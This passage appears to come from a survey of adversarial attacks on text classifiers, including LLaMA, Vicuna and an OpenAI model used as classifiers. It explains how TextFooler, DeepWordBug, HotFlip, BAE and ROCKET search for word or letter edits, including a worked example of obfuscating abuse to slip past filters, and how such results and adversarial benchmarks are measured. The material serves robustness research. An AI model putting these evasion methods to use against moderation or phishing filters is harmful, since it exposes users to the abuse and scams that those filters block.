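If deleting the word changes the label to $\bar{Y}$, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, $F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)$. In the example, only deleting "superb" changes the label, lowering the positive score by 0.55 and raising the negative score by the same amount.

| Deleted word | Positive score without it | Importance |
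|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| cast | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| story | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.96 | −0.06 |

TextFooler doesn't replace common function words such as "the", "is" and "but", because doing so tends to ruin the grammar. It starts with the most important of the other words, "superb", and lists up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of "superb". Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Researchers had adjusted these embeddings to bring synonyms closer together.

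Suppose the list of candidate replacements contains "excellent", "splendid", "wondrous", "superbly" and "delicious". A part-of-speech check removes "superbly" because it is an adverb. TextFooler then uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns whole sentences into lists of numbers, to reject any replacement that makes the new sentence too different from the original. This might remove "delicious".

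TextFooler then submits the review with each of the three remaining words, and the positive scores are 0.84 for "excellent", 0.71 for "splendid" and 0.58 for "wondrous". None of them changes the label, so it keeps "wondrous", which has the lowest score, and moves on to "cast". The replacements "ensemble" and "troupe" pass the checks and, combined with "wondrous", bring the positive score down to 0.44 and 0.39. Both versions now get the wrong label, so TextFooler chooses between them by similarity to the original sentence instead of by score. It picks, say, "The story is slow but the ensemble is wondrous" and stops.

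The attack changed two words out of nine. It used 15 queries: one for the original text, nine for deletions, three for "superb" and two for "cast". It never tested whether "splendid" and "troupe" together would also have worked. A search that settles one word at a time is called greedy. In the earlier example of ten positions with five possible words each, it submits at most 40 replacements instead of almost ten million variants, but it can miss a combination that works.

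Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT on about 1,000 test examples from each dataset. In the table, MR contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains full film reviews, Yelp contains business reviews, and AG News contains short news items on four topics.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
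| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

Much of the attack's success comes from ranking words by importance. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead and changed the same share of them, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI. This agrees with the finding by Yang, Huang and colleagues that BERT withstands most random synonym substitutions. The sentence-similarity check matters less to the attack's success. Without it, accuracy on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, but the replacements got worse. In one review, the check led TextFooler to replace "expressive" with "affective" instead of "diction".

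### Letters, masked words and gradients

Many other attacks keep most of this design and change one or two parts. The table follows the versions in TextAttack.

| Attack | Change to the text | Main constraints | Search | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonym from word embeddings | Part of speech, word and sentence similarity | Greedy, most important word first | Scores |
| DeepWordBug | Letter edits | Edit distance | Greedy, most important word first | Scores |
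| TextBugger | Letter edits | Sentence similarity | Greedy, most important word first | Scores |
| BAE | Word that BERT predicts | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important word first | Scores |
| BERT-Attack | Word or word pieces that BERT predicts | Sentence similarity, share of words changed | Greedy, most important word first | Scores |
| HotFlip | Word chosen by gradient | Part of speech, word similarity, number of words changed | Several partial solutions at once | Gradients |

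DeepWordBug, introduced by Gao and colleagues in 2018, deliberately misspells important words. It swaps two neighbouring letters ("Team" becomes "Taem"), replaces one ("Texm"), deletes one ("Tem") or inserts one ("Tezam"). People can usually still read the word, but many classifiers of the time looked words up in a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding, so one wrong letter was enough to remove the meaning of "superb" from the input. BERT instead splits unfamiliar words into known fragments, but this gives only limited protection. In tests by Morris and colleagues, DeepWordBug succeeded against BERT on 78.2% of MR examples and 60.7% of AG News examples. TextBugger makes similar edits and adds the sentence-similarity check. A spelling checker can catch many such edits, which is one reason Dong and colleagues concentrate on word substitutions.

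BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT in its original role as a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The attack hides an important word and takes BERT's most likely predictions as candidates. These fit the grammar and context well but may not be synonyms. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), BAE replaced "powerful" with "short" in a description of a piece of filmmaking, which fits the sentence but removes the praise. How far the meaning can shift therefore depends heavily on the attack's constraints. TextAttack's version of BAE requires a sentence similarity of about 0.94, whereas its version of BERT-Attack requires only 0.2 and can change up to 40% of the words.

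HotFlip uses gradients, but only to choose between real letters or words. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each position in the text as a list of zeros with a single one, which marks the letter at that position. Replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ at position $i$ moves the one to a different place in the list. If $J$ is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, the replacement changes it by approximately

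$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

A single gradient computation gives this estimate for every letter at every position. Checking each replacement exactly would take 13,800 queries for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and flipping a letter is not a small change, so HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each edit. It also uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step so that one bad early choice does not ruin the attack.

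HotFlip succeeded 98% of the time against a classifier that reads news items letter by letter. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier relabel a story about a South African township from world news to science and technology. But when Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the method to whole words, they found adversarial examples for only 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. They required each replacement word to have a similarity above 0.8 to the original, and their examples changed only one or two words. TextFooler used a threshold of 0.7 and changed as many words as it needed. It reduced the same type of network to 2.8% accuracy on MR, even without access to gradients. The looser constraints probably mattered more in this comparison than the attacker's knowledge of the model.

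### How to measure an attack

Accuracy under attack and the attack success rate both measure how often an attack works. The success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack changes. The share of words changed is the number of positions where the altered text differs from the original, divided by the length of the text. The number of queries is how many texts the attack submits to the classifier per example.

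Singh and colleagues compared three attacks on a BERT model that had 84.2% accuracy on the MR dataset before any attack. A2T uses gradients to rank the words in a text, then replaces them with synonyms. GAversary, their own attack, is a genetic search that uses the model's output scores. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries |
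|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 29% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 57% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 77% | 20.7% | 133 |

GAversary has the highest success rate of the attacks but does worst on the other two measures. It was less successful on AG News, where it lowered BERT's accuracy only from 95.1% to 73.2%, a success rate of 23%. On MR, it made twice as many queries as BAE but took only about 4% longer, so a developer testing a model on a local computer may hardly notice the difference. But an outsider who sends 133 near-identical reviews to a website could attract attention.

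A limit on queries can greatly change an attack's success rate. Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on the MR dataset and stopped it after a fixed number of queries. It succeeded 14% of the time with 50 queries, 52% with 100 and 73% with 150. The label-only attacks in the same study succeeded 91% of the time with 50 queries, even though they had less information than TextFooler, because they accepted worse texts. The label-only attack that altered its texts most changed 31% of the words, compared with 11% for TextFooler. Such heavy rewriting makes it less certain that readers would still give the original label.

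Attack success rates are also less reliable when few examples were attacked. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that BERT-Attack had a 0% success rate against RoBERTa and call the model perfectly robust to it. In one of their tests, RoBERTa labelled only seven of the 20 examples correctly before the attack, so the rate is based on seven attempts. Even if the true success rate were 35%, all seven attempts would fail about one time in twenty. In another test, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 48% to 3%. But guessing would score about 48% on a task with two labels, which suggests that the model was not working properly before the attack.

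### Large language models as classifiers

Guo and colleagues also attacked the language models LLaMA 2 Chat and Vicuna, each with seven billion parameters, and a model they call GPT-4o but list as a variant of GPT-4o mini. The models labelled reviews as positive or negative. The attacks used only these labels and could make up to 50 queries per text on MR and 200 on Yelp. The table includes BERT under the same limits. The shares of words changed are for LBA.

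| Target | Success on MR | Words changed, MR | Success on Yelp | Words changed, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 14% | 97% | 8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | about 90% | 15% | 63% | 13% |
| Vicuna 7B | 97% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini variant | 72% | 20% | 51% | 22% |

On short reviews, the two seven-billion-parameter models were about as easy to fool as BERT. The OpenAI model was harder to fool on both datasets and took more changes, but the attacks still succeeded at least half the time. Those successes needed a lot of rewriting. Yelp reviews average 152 words, so changing 22% of the words in an average review means replacing about 34. The four label-only attacks that Guo and colleagues compared on these models had the same success rate as one another within each dataset, because they all begin by randomly replacing words with synonyms in the same way. Their later, more sophisticated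 steps only improve the quality of the text.

The query limits are realistic for an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but less realistic for one who is trying to limit spending. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez reported for prompted models, 200 queries would cost between 17 and 42 cents.

In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) tested LLaMA 2 on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, detecting duplicate questions and natural language inference (MultiNLI). They used AdvGLUE++, a collection of texts already altered with TextFooler, TextBugger and other attacks, so their results show how well existing attacks transfer to a model, not how well it would withstand a new search for alterations that fool it. The chat versions generally lost more accuracy on the altered texts than the base versions, which aren't trained to follow instructions. Further training on mathematics or programming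 often made the drop in accuracy larger, and compressing the model often made it smaller.

Asante and colleagues attribute the weakness of the chat versions to these models' tendency to follow instructions. This explanation is doubtful for synonym swaps and typos, which contain no instructions. The way they measure robustness may also explain part of the weakness. They report the drop in accuracy, which makes models that are less accurate to begin with look better, and the chat versions do well on clean texts. The same measure could make compressed models look more robust than they are.

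Attacks on ordinary classification tasks have mostly targeted models that are now outdated. *SEP-Attack* targets Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 as they classify news topics and Yelp reviews. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) targets somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. None of these was a leading model by late 2026. The difference between Vicuna and the OpenAI model in the table is large enough that success rates on older models are a poor guide to the newest ones.

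## How many successful attacks are real errors?

An attack program can query the classifier for its label, but it cannot look up the correct label of an altered text. It assumes that the correct label is unchanged if the text passes its automatic filters, such as TextFooler's similarity checks. This assumption is often wrong, so published success rates include cases where the classifier was right to change its answer.

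### When a synonym changes the verdict

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TextFooler's attack on BERT. The original sentence praised a film as "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. Most readers would probably change their label too, so $O(x')\neq O(x)$, but the attack counted the result as a success.

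Neither of TextFooler's similarity checks tests whether the correct label has changed. "Riveting" and "baffling" can have similar embeddings because they appear in similar places in film reviews. The original and altered sentences can also score as similar because more than half of the sentence, including the filmmakers' names, stayed the same.

The search also favours the filters' mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the variants that pass the filters have a new correct label, and that the classifier follows the new label in 90% of those cases. Suppose also that it wrongly changes its answer on 2% of the other variants. With these invented figures, the share of label changes that are not errors is

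$$\frac{0.05\times 0.90}{0.05\times 0.90+0.95\times 0.02}\approx 0.70$$

Even if a filter lets through only 5% bad variants, most of an attack's apparent successes can be false, and the false share rises as the classifier makes fewer real errors. Many filters are also neural networks with their own weaknesses. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) explores attacking the filters directly.

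Early research did little to check whether the correct label stayed the same after an attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) found that few of the attacks it covered included measures to keep it the same. Developers who did ask people to check usually asked very few. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) counts two participants for TextFooler and three each for HotFlip, BAE and BERT-Attack.

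### Stricter filters

Morris and colleagues had crowd workers judge 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, with ten ratings per example. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. A valid example needed an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70. The wording of the question affects the ratings, because people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

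The altered texts also read badly. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Workers shown single sentences from film reviews told real ones from TextFooler's with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches like TextFooler but has stricter filters. They required a word similarity of at least 0.9, based on workers' ratings of word pairs. (They give TextFooler's threshold as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7.) For sentence similarity, they generated examples at five thresholds and chose 0.98, where workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same. They also rejected any change that added a grammatical error. With these filters, most attacks on BERT failed.

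| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

Removing the word threshold raised the success rate on MR the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. Under the same strict filters, a more thorough genetic search succeeded on only 12.0% of MR examples and needed more than 160 times as many queries. BERT is therefore fairly robust to the substitutions that these filters allow.

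The other 76 points on MR may include some real errors. A threshold strict enough to exclude most bad substitutions will also exclude some good ones. Preserving the meaning is also a stricter condition than preserving the label, since a negative review can lose some of its meaning and still be negative.

Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 people short reviews, some altered by one of nine attacks, and asked whether each was positive or negative. For TextFooler's examples, 85.9% of the answers matched the original label, compared with 88.8% for unaltered reviews, and the difference was not statistically significant. On this evidence, most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews are real errors, even when the text is clumsy. Across all nine attacks together, the match rate was lower, at 71.9%, and for BAE it was only 55.4%, which is close to guessing.

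### A corrected success rate

Labels in natural language inference are more fragile than sentiment labels, because the relation between two sentences can depend on a single word. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested this on MultiNLI and on AG News, which labels news articles by topic. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and also tested them on text from other domains. They then attacked the models on 100 examples from each dataset, using TextFooler, TextBugger, DeepWordBug, BAE and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary.

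Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to determine the correct label of each altered text. They also trained a BERT model to distinguish original texts from those altered by TextFooler, and used it to detect altered texts from all five attacks.

Let $C$ be the set of examples that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, $y$ the original correct label and $x'$ the attack's final text. The usual success rate is

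$$\text{ASR}_{\text{old}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')\neq y\right]$$

The corrected rate adds two conditions. The correct label must be unchanged, and the detector $d$ must accept the text as real:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')\neq y,\ O(x')=y,\ d(x')=\text{real}\right]$$

TextFooler's rate against GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, fell from 94.9% to 6% on MultiNLI. DeepWordBug's rate fell the least of the five attacks on MultiNLI, but still by an average of 51.5 points across the models. On AG News, it fell by 20.3 points.

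These falls combine two different things. A changed label means that the attack never found an error, whereas a detected attack did find one and another program caught it. The difference between the two rates is the sum of the two shares:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{old}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{new}}=\underbrace{\Pr\left[f(x')\neq y,\ O(x')\neq y\right]}_{\text{changed labels}}+\underbrace{\Pr\left[f(x')\neq y,\ O(x')=y,\ d(x')=\text{attack}\right]}_{\text{detector}}$$

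On MultiNLI, GPT-4 judged that TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS had each changed the correct label of about 40% of the examples, averaged over the models. The rate was higher for BAE and lower for DeepWordBug. If GPT2-XL was typical, changed labels account for at most 40 points of its 89-point fall under TextFooler, and the detector accounts for at least 49. By this estimate, TextFooler found real errors on at least 55% of the examples, far below 94.9% but far above 6%.

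In one successful attack on MultiNLI, BAE changed "smiled" to "shuddered" in the premise, while the hypothesis still described a pleased expression. The classifier correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction. A news item's topic is harder to change by accident, because many of its words indicate the same topic. On AG News, the attacks changed between 11% and 32% of the labels.

### How reliable are the judge and the detector?

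Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 gets 10% to 20% of these labels wrong. For example, DeepWordBug changed "bait" to "bjit" in a hypothesis, and GPT-4 labelled the pair a contradiction, although the dataset labels it neutral. One wrong letter is unlikely to have changed the relation between the sentences, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

GPT-4's labelling mistakes inflate the measured label-change rate, because any wrong judgment about a text whose true label is unchanged counts as a change. If the mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong labels, a measured rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of about 35% when GPT-4's error rate is 10%, and about 29% when it is 20%.

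Unreadable texts, by contrast, inflate the estimate of real errors. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and could not clearly label 35% of TextFooler's MultiNLI examples, but GPT-4 had to label these anyway. If none of them were among the texts whose labels GPT-4 judged to have changed, not counting them as real errors would lower the 55% to about 20%. The share of unclear examples was 17% for DeepWordBug on MultiNLI, and 12% and 4% for the two attacks on AG News.

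On MultiNLI, the detector caught between 40% and 84% of the attacks it had not seen in training, except for BAE's, which it caught less often. It also flagged 6.6% of unaltered MultiNLI examples and 0.8% of unaltered news items. If one input in a thousand were an attack, a detector with the MultiNLI false-positive rate would flag about 66 unaltered texts for every attack it received.

In these experiments, each attack searched against the classifier alone, and the detector was run only on the finished text. The 6% therefore applies only to an attacker who is unaware of the detector. An informed attacker could treat a rejection like an unchanged label and keep searching, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. BAE's results suggest that an informed attacker would do better, since BAE often got past the detector without being designed to. How much better is unclear, because fewer variants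 fool both models than fool the classifier alone.

The label correction can be too harsh for a similar reason. An attack stops at the first variant that changes the classifier's answer. If that variant's correct label has also changed, the formula counts the attack as a failure, even if a few more queries would have found a valid variant.

### Does an attacker need to be subtle?

The requirement that changes be small and natural-looking has always been only weakly connected to security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no real-world case in which an attacker needed the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original to people.

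*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao et al., 2022) makes the same argument for text. Someone who wants to post abuse has to get past the filter and still be understood, but doesn't need to hide the edits. In the paper's example, the sender of an obscene message puts a space inside a swear word and adds "peace" three times at the end. Anyone can see the changes, and the message is as obscene as before. PWWS replaced "place" with "topographic" and "toaster" with "wassailer", which is just as conspicuous but also loses the meaning.

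They turned such tricks into an attack called ROCKET, which uses only the classifier's label. It adds distracting words and then makes random letter edits until the label changes. On tweets labelled for hate speech, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78. DeepWordBug at its higher setting succeeded more often than ROCKET, at 85.4%. A developer who had tested this classifier only with TextFooler would have thought it much safer than it was. But on one set of spam emails, no attack succeeded more than 2.2% of the time.

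Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view, because fake news and phishing emails have to convince a reader after they pass the filter. Their participants thought a computer had written 60.3% of the altered reviews, compared with 21.4% of the originals. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* gives the example of a lottery scam in broken English, which might pass a filter but would make most users hesitate.

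The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Chen, Gao and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the threat. A test for a phishing filter should therefore require natural text. A test for an abuse filter should allow visible misspellings and added words, but let the attacker see only the filter's labels and make only a few queries.

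Under either position, an attack that changes the correct label does not reveal a real error. Chen, Gao and colleagues give first priority to preserving the message, fooling the filter and using few queries, and second priority to small changes and fluency. If an attack alters a hateful tweet so much that it no longer reads as hateful, the filter is right to let it through.

Newer work has adopted only part of this. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses the security datasets that Chen, Gao and colleagues collected, but still measures text quality by sentence similarity, fluency and grammatical errors. SCALA, an attack described in Logical Hacking's *imperceptible black box adversarial perturbations* (2025), is still designed to make changes that nobody notices.

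### Testing the model instead of the attack

Researchers are rewarded for reporting the highest attack success rate, which gives them a reason to accept poor texts. A year later, much the same team proposed an alternative in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023). They start from what a developer needs to know about one model and use attacks only as measuring tools.

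Chen, Gao and colleagues first had people check the output of existing attacks, and judged only 25.5% of BERT-Attack's examples valid and 20.0% of those from PSO, a synonym attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave the original label to 71.1% and 63.5% of the examples from the same two attacks. The two studies' use of different reviews may explain part of the gap. Chen, Gao and colleagues' stricter standard also explains part of it, because they reject texts that keep their label but lose their meaning.

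Their framework tests eight kinds of change separately. Three affect letters (typos, lookalike characters and sound-alike spellings), three affect words (synonyms, words that fit the context and changed endings), and two affect whole sentences (new syntax and added distractions). They mark each kind as likely to come from ordinary users, attackers or both, so developers can pick the ones that matter for their product. For each text and each amount of change, the framework generates at least 100 variants. It reports the average and worst-case accuracy over these variants.

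Average and worst-case accuracy can be far apart, as Yang, Huang and colleagues found with synonyms. RoBERTa had 95.3% accuracy on unaltered film-review sentences. With random typos at the lowest level of change, 5%, its average accuracy was 90.1% but its worst-case accuracy was 35.5%. At 10%, the figures were 84.5% and 13.5%.

To deal with invalid examples, the framework gives less weight to heavily altered texts. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ are the scores from the largest amount of change to the smallest, the final score is $V_n$, where $V_1=\theta_1$ and

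$$V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\theta_t$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the smallest change gets half the weight, the next smallest a quarter, and so on. With these weights, RoBERTa's worst-case scores for typos combine to 21.4%. A higher $\beta$ gives more weight to larger changes, although the paper describes the opposite effect.

Human ratings partly support this weighting. In annotations by Chen, Gao and colleagues, the amount of change predicted validity better than sentence similarity, grammar or fluency did. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relation between the number of altered words and whether people gave the original label, but found that more changes made the meaning less clear. The weighting therefore protects the meaning better than it protects the label. In one invalid example from Chen, Gao and colleagues, BERT-Attack turned "I love the way" into "I hate the way". Because this reversal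 changes only one word, it can occur at the amounts of change that count most towards the final score. People have to read the altered texts to catch such cases, as they did for the AdvGLUE benchmark.

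## Why are adversarial benchmarks built, and what does a score on one mean?

An adversarial benchmark is a fixed test set of examples that people altered, wrote or selected because models get them wrong. Unlike an attack, which searches for the weaknesses of one particular classifier, a benchmark gives every classifier the same examples, so comparisons are easy to run and repeat. The meaning of those comparisons depends on how people made or chose the examples.

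### Four reasons to build one

Ordinary test sets stop being informative once models score near the top. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks from 2018, lasted about a year as a useful test. The researchers who assembled its successor, SuperGLUE, had to leave out most of the submitted tasks because BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowd workers (Bowman and Dahl, 2021, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*).

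Small gains are also harder to detect when accuracy is close to 100%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but by the standard-error formula, detecting it takes about 12 times as many test examples (Bowman and Dahl put the figure at about 100 times). Harder examples lower scores, which makes differences between models easier to detect.

Shortcuts are another reason. To expose one, a tester needs examples where it gives the wrong answer, like those in HANS.

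People also try to fool some classifiers. Kiela and colleagues argue that, for systems in critical roles, the average case is much less interesting than the worst case.

Finally, random sampling can miss rare failures. If one text in a thousand triggers a failure, a random test of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing no such text. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give an example from parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Their parser scored 95.7% on a standard test. They then tested whether it could tell if a phrase beginning with a preposition belongs to the verb or the noun before it. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks", but if it is replaced by "with great urgency", the new phrase belongs to "demanded".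 The parser got both versions right for only 17.3% of the sentences. Gardner and colleagues doubt that an ordinary test would have found this problem, because such phrases are rare and annotating sentences is expensive.

A benchmark that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. Hard examples of any kind leave more room for improvement, but a developer worried about hostile users needs the kinds of text those users would write.

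### Altering existing examples: AdvGLUE

The most direct way to build an adversarial benchmark is to run attacks and save the results. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) did this for five GLUE tasks: sentiment, duplicate questions and three forms of NLI. Some of the attacks, including TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, change words. Others rephrase whole sentences or add distractions such as a random web address.

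Wang, Xu and colleagues ran the attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models (a group whose predictions are combined), and kept only the altered texts that fooled all three. They also removed texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers who had passed a practice test then labelled each remaining text. A text stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them gave it the original text's label. The researchers also added examples from existing hand-made tests, which brought the test set to 4,978.

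The filtering removed most of what the attacks produced. On film-review sentences, TextFooler's success rate was 95.4% before filtering and 9.0% after it. Across the five tasks, the average share discarded was between 86% and 96%. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts because they failed to fool all three models or changed too many words. Of the texts that remained, 30% to 40% were rejected because the human annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. At the midpoints of these ranges, the automatic filters would remove 70 of every 100 successful attacks and the annotators another 18, leaving 12. The annotators therefore rejected about 60% of the texts they saw. These figures don't support the paper's summary, which describes around 90% of the examples as changing the meaning or misleading human annotators.

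Wang, Xu and colleagues then tested the large versions of six models, fine-tuned on the ordinary GLUE training data. The scores are averages over tasks.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

ELECTRA had the highest GLUE score but the second-lowest AdvGLUE score. BERT and RoBERTa were at a disadvantage on AdvGLUE because its attack-generated word changes were included only if they fooled models of those two types. The BERT and RoBERTa models tested were trained separately from the ones attacked, so they did not make all the same mistakes.

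The human-written examples were harder than the automatic ones. DeBERTa labelled 65.1% of the TextFooler-style examples correctly but 22.8% of those from Adversarial NLI, which crowd workers wrote from scratch.

### Writing new examples: Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each crowd worker a short passage as the premise and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Workers earned a bonus for each successful attempt if other workers confirmed the label. At least two people checked each one, and a third broke ties.

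In one pair, the passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and asked workers to fool it. Each round's test set contains only confirmed examples that had fooled the model. The three sets combined are known as ANLI.

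| Round | Model to fool | Source of passages | Verified error rate | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 1,000 |
| 2 | RoBERTa ensemble | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 | RoBERTa ensemble, retrained | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 8.6% | 1,200 |

The verified error rate is the share of the workers' examples that fooled the model and passed the check. It rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of passage, but fell to 6.9% for Wikipedia passages alone. The workers also changed their methods, using reasoning about numbers and dates in 38% of a sample from round 1 but less often in each later round.

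The BERT model from round 1 scores 0% on that round's test set because the set contains only examples that fooled it. The best RoBERTa model in the paper, which was trained on data from all three rounds, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets, where guessing scores about 33%. A version given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so including the premise barely helped on the later two rounds. Nie and colleagues conclude that these test sets were too difficult for the models of the time. But the hypothesis-only scores are above chance, so collecting examples in this way did not completely remove clues to the label in how people write hypotheses.

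Dynabench, led by Facebook researchers, turned this procedure into a public web platform. It began with NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. People try to fool a live model, other people check the examples that succeed, and the next round uses a better model. For sentiment, Kiela and colleagues found that workers who edited a real review sentence produced more varied language than those who wrote a sentence from scratch.

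Kiela and colleagues report verified error rates on Dynabench of 33% for NLI, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech. The NLI figure is much higher than the overall 9.5% that Nie and colleagues report for ANLI. Dynabench has 170,294 NLI examples, only about 1,000 more than ANLI, so the new examples cannot explain the difference. The two papers probably count attempts differently, so comparing their error rates directly could be misleading.

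### Selecting examples: SWAG, HellaSwag and AFLite

A third kind of benchmark is built by adversarial filtering, which starts with a large supply of examples and uses a model to remove the easy ones. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for a multiple-choice task in which a model reads the start of a video caption and chooses the most plausible of four endings. One ending is real, and a language model wrote the other three.

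The danger is that a classifier could recognise machine-written text by its style without understanding the situation. To prevent this, Zellers and colleagues generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and repeatedly did the following:

1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a group of simple classifiers on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones, using clues such as length and word choice.
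3. In the test part, replace wrong endings that the classifiers find easy with others that fool them.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed nonsensical endings and any that seemed better than the real one. People scored 88% on the finished questions, and the best models at the time scored below 60%.

BERT reached 86% within months. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated why. BERT still scored 74.8% when it was trained and tested without the start of the caption, so it could pick most of the right answers from the endings alone. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. BERT was detecting traces of machine writing that the simple classifiers could not. When the researchers repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the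 old language model could not write convincing enough endings.

HellaSwag therefore uses a better generator, 
which is an early GPT model, and uses BERT as the filter. It also adds longer passages from how-to articles. People scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%, while guessing would score 25%. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which suggests that it had learned the style of one dataset rather than the task.

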